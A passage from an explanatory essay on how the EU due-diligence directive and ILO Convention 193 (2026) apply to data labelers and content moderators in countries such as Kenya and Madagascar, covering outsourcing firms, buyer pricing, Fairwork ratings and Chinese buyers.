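The EU also dropped plans for a common right to sue companies that break the rules, so victims will have to rely on national law. Another change may be better for workers. The original directive required a company, as a last resort, to end its relationship with a supplier, while the reduced version requires the company only to suspend it. Ending a contract is a poor way to help the people who work on it, as the layoffs at Sama showed.

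To escape this directive, an American developer would have to give up much of its European business. Moving its labeling from Kenya to Ghana would not be enough. But the law mainly requires companies to look for risks and respond to them, and the cheapest response may be to buy from a country with fewer known problems. That would move data work away from the least protected people, who would lose the income.

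### What Convention 193 requires

A treaty could remove the difference between A and C if both countries joined and enforced it. The closest thing to such a treaty is the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards, adopted it on June 12, 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

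These are delegates' votes. Each country has four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. According to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and similar businesses, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against and 11 others abstained, including Germany, Britain, India and Bangladesh. If each government's two delegates voted the same way, governments cast half of the votes against and 22 of the 36 abstentions.

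American opposition to the Convention matters less to workers abroad because a country that ratifies it must apply it to platforms operating there and to people working there, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Ogletree, a US employment law firm, expects the Convention to affect American companies that use platform workers in countries that ratify it and write it into their law. India's position may matter more because so many people do data work there. India abstained but can still ratify.

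The Convention defines a digital labor platform as a company or person that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organize or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. It covers online work and people in the informal economy, whether they are employees or self-employed. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives data labeling and content moderation as examples. Governments may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms where serious difficulties arise, but they must first consult employers and unions and later explain the exclusion to the ILO.

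The Convention requires governments to make sure that workers receive what they are owed on time and in full, and that platforms explain any deductions. Employees must earn at least the minimum wage, where there is one, but governments only have to consider a minimum for the self-employed. Kenya could ratify the Convention and still let a platform pay contractors a penny a task.

In *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026) urged negotiators to count training, waiting and preparation as paid time. The adopted text doesn't do this, and it would not automatically help the Americans who spend hours at their computers waiting for tasks.

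**Automated decisions.** The Convention requires platforms to tell people before they start work whether software will monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work, and how much this affects their working conditions. Bot Populi, a website about technology and society, points out that the Convention does not specify what these disclosures must contain. So a platform might say that software ranks its annotators without explaining what lowers their rank.

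If an automated decision seriously harms someone's access to work, she can ask for a written explanation. She can also ask for a review if the decision closes her account or withholds money due to her, and the platform must involve people in the process. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to reverse the decision, because running the same software again would not be a real review. De Stefano acknowledges that negotiators settled this article of the convention in private, so there is little record of what they meant.

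The right to a review may be of limited use to data workers because it applies only to decisions that software makes, and on many platforms the client decides whether to reject a label. If the terms allow a client to reject work without paying, the platform can also argue that no money was due.

The Convention also prohibits closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. De Stefano reads "unlawful" broadly enough to include arbitrary closures. On that reading, a Kenyan who lost a Remotasks account without a clear reason might have had a case. A platform could still argue that leaving the country was an ordinary business decision.

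**Personal data.** Platforms must process workers' data for the legitimate purpose they collected it for, and must let workers see, correct and delete it, subject to record-keeping laws. This could give a labeler in Nairobi a local version of the rights that former moderators had to claim under European law. The benefit to someone who sells selfies as part of the work is less clear. She could ask the platform to delete its copies, but the article does not mention copies held by clients or models already trained on her selfies.

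Salim Wagner and colleagues also wanted limits on non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from organizing or talking about their work. The Convention protects the right to organize but does not mention such agreements. It does require governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and companies could use that requirement to justify keeping workers quiet.

**Work across borders.** The law of the country where a person works should "preferably" govern her terms of work, a wording that leaves room for exceptions in national law and international agreements. De Stefano argues that a platform still cannot use its contract to force a worker into a distant court, because a separate article promises her easy access to a remedy. This is a reasonable reading, but no court has tested it, and a Filipino worker who is owed $60 is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit that would.

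### Few ratifications, some early influence

The Convention takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, and then only in those countries. Macia (2026) reported from Brazil, in *Lula envia ao Congresso convenção que adiou julgamento no STF sobre trabalho*, that no country had ratified it by November 9, 2026. So it cannot take effect before late 2027.

Brazil's president had just sent the text to Congress. If Congress approves, the government still has to decide whether to ratify. In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, Littler, another US employment law firm, considers American ratification unlikely and expects more from Europe.

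In June, the president of Brazil's Supreme Court postponed a case about whether drivers are employees of the apps they work for, so that the parties could comment on the new Convention. Courts elsewhere may also use ILO standards to interpret their own law before their governments ratify them, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains.

More detailed guidance will take longer. The ILO had planned to adopt a non-binding recommendation on how to implement the Convention, but Human Rights Watch reports that the negotiators ran out of time.

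### Employees of outsourcing firms

In Nairobi and Antananarivo, many people worked in the offices of outsourcing firms, and the Convention probably does not cover most of them. Before the final negotiations, Equidem's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Must Include Outsourced and Migrant Workers* warned that millions of outsourced workers were "invisible" to the protections under discussion.

The adopted text addresses intermediaries. An intermediary is a company or person that supplies a platform worker's labor, either through contracts with both the platform and the worker or as part of a subcontracting chain between them. Governments that allow intermediaries must decide which duties belong to the intermediary and which to the platform. If Scale AI passed tasks from its platform to a firm in Nairobi, the firm's employees would probably be covered.

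This definition applies only if there is a platform in the chain, so when Meta hired Sama directly, Sama's employees could rely on the Convention only if Sama or Meta counted as a platform. One of them arguably did, because Sama organized paid work at Meta's request and, according to a former employee, Meta's software tracked productivity. If software also decided who received which task, the arrangement would come close to the Convention's definition.

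But a definition that broad would also count many call centers as platforms, which most readers of the text do not seem to expect. Wolters Kluwer contrasts platform workers with people in conventional organizations, who can be subject to the same kind of software without having the same rights.

| Workers | Would the Convention cover them if their country ratified it? |
|---|---|
| Venezuelans with Remotasks or Appen accounts | Yes |
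| Relatives in Madagascar sharing one person's platform account | Probably, with the account holder as an intermediary |
| Sama's employees on Meta's contract | Doubtful, unless Sama or Meta counts as a platform |
| Malagasy office staff labeling canteen trays for a French start-up | Probably not |
| Indian tailors whose employer told them to wear cameras | Almost certainly not |

Office workers outside the Convention usually still have an employment contract and a minimum wage, which many platform workers lack. But they have no claim on the lead company, and the Convention gives even platform workers little help with that. It assigns duties to platforms and intermediaries, but none specifically to a client that orders the work and sets the price.

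A company that wanted to avoid the Convention could therefore replace a platform with a conventional outsourcing firm. That would be an improvement for some workers, but perhaps not for all. Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), based on interviews with more than 200 delivery and data workers, found wage theft and retaliation against people hired through such firms.

### Jobs against standards

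Host governments have a serious argument for caution about new rules. In the experiment by Atkin and Schoar, a referral to a job at Sama raised young Kenyans' earnings by 37%. If a new rule sent such jobs to another country, the people it was meant to help could be worse off. Meta's departure for Accra shows that companies do move this work between countries.

Employers' representatives at the ILO wanted flexible rules that allow for differences between countries, and the head of the International Organisation of Employers praised the result because each country can decide who is an employee under its own law, as Nation Thailand reported. A rule written for drivers in Paris may not suit a Kenyan student who labels images for a few hours a week. But if countries define employment differently, a platform could look for the one with the narrowest definition.

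Unions and rights groups answer that a common minimum prevents countries from undercutting one another. In the cost example, if A and C both adopted the 5-cent rule, neither would lose work to the other. This is a good reason for governments in poorer countries to negotiate together, especially if they compete closely, as Madagascar and Senegal do for work in French.

Convention 193 gives them only part of that protection. It sets no international minimum wage, and it lets each government decide whether contractors get a minimum wage. If Senegal extended its minimum wage to self-employed annotators and Madagascar considered doing so but declined, both could comply with the Convention, and labor would still be cheaper in Madagascar. The rights to an explanation, to organize and to see one's data are easier to standardize across countries because they do not depend on local prices.

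### The price the buyer sets

Neither a national rule nor a common minimum will help workers much if the buyer refuses to pay more. In a simple example, the buyer at Site A pays 21 cents per usable label, which gives the supplier about 15 cents for each label its workers make. The supplier spends 10 cents of that on pay and 5 on review, which leaves no profit. If the new rule costs another 5 cents per label and the buyer's price stays the same, the supplier can stop reviewing the work or cut pay to 5 cents a label.

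A minimum hourly wage doesn't necessarily prevent this. The supplier can keep paying the legal wage but demand twice as many labels an hour, leaving workers half as much time to look at each image. A supplier that depends on one large client is in a weak position to ask for a higher price instead.

Rules on suppliers work better when buyers share the cost. The EU's due-diligence directive can require a large company to change its purchasing practices if they contribute to abuses. Some buyers also set their own wage conditions, such as Anthropic's minimum of $16 an hour for labelers. These conditions can still apply when the work moves to another country, but the buyer can drop them at any time, and workers usually cannot enforce a contract they have never seen.

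Another voluntary approach is Fairwork's ratings, which give companies up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Sama changed its policies after its first assessment, which suggests that a rating can push a company to improve its rules, though Sama was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity at the time. Its score later fell, so the improvement seems to have been hard to sustain.

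Better scores could help workers more if buyers gave higher-scoring suppliers longer contracts or higher prices. Sama's rating did not keep Meta from ending their contract. Competitors have little encouragement to pay for breaks and counseling when a supplier that did so loses its main client.

### Chinese buyers

Another objection to strict rules is that American companies would leave and Chinese ones would replace them on worse terms. Rest of World found Chinese companies recruiting informally in Kenya, which gives some support to the prediction about Chinese companies but not to the prediction that American ones would leave.

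This objection is stronger against laws that depend on where the buyer does business. French and German laws would not affect a Chinese company with no significant business in either country, and the EU directive would apply only if the company earned enough in Europe. A Kenyan law could cover both American and Chinese buyers. RIPESS did not list China among the governments that voted against Convention 193 or abstained. Kenya would not need China to ratify the convention before applying it to Chinese platforms operating in Kenya.

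Finding the employer would be difficult. A recruiter who sends images to a chat group and pays people by phone may not use automated decision-making, so the arrangement might not count as a platform. Ordinary Kenyan employment law could still apply, but an inspector would first need a worker willing to talk and the name of someone to hold responsible.
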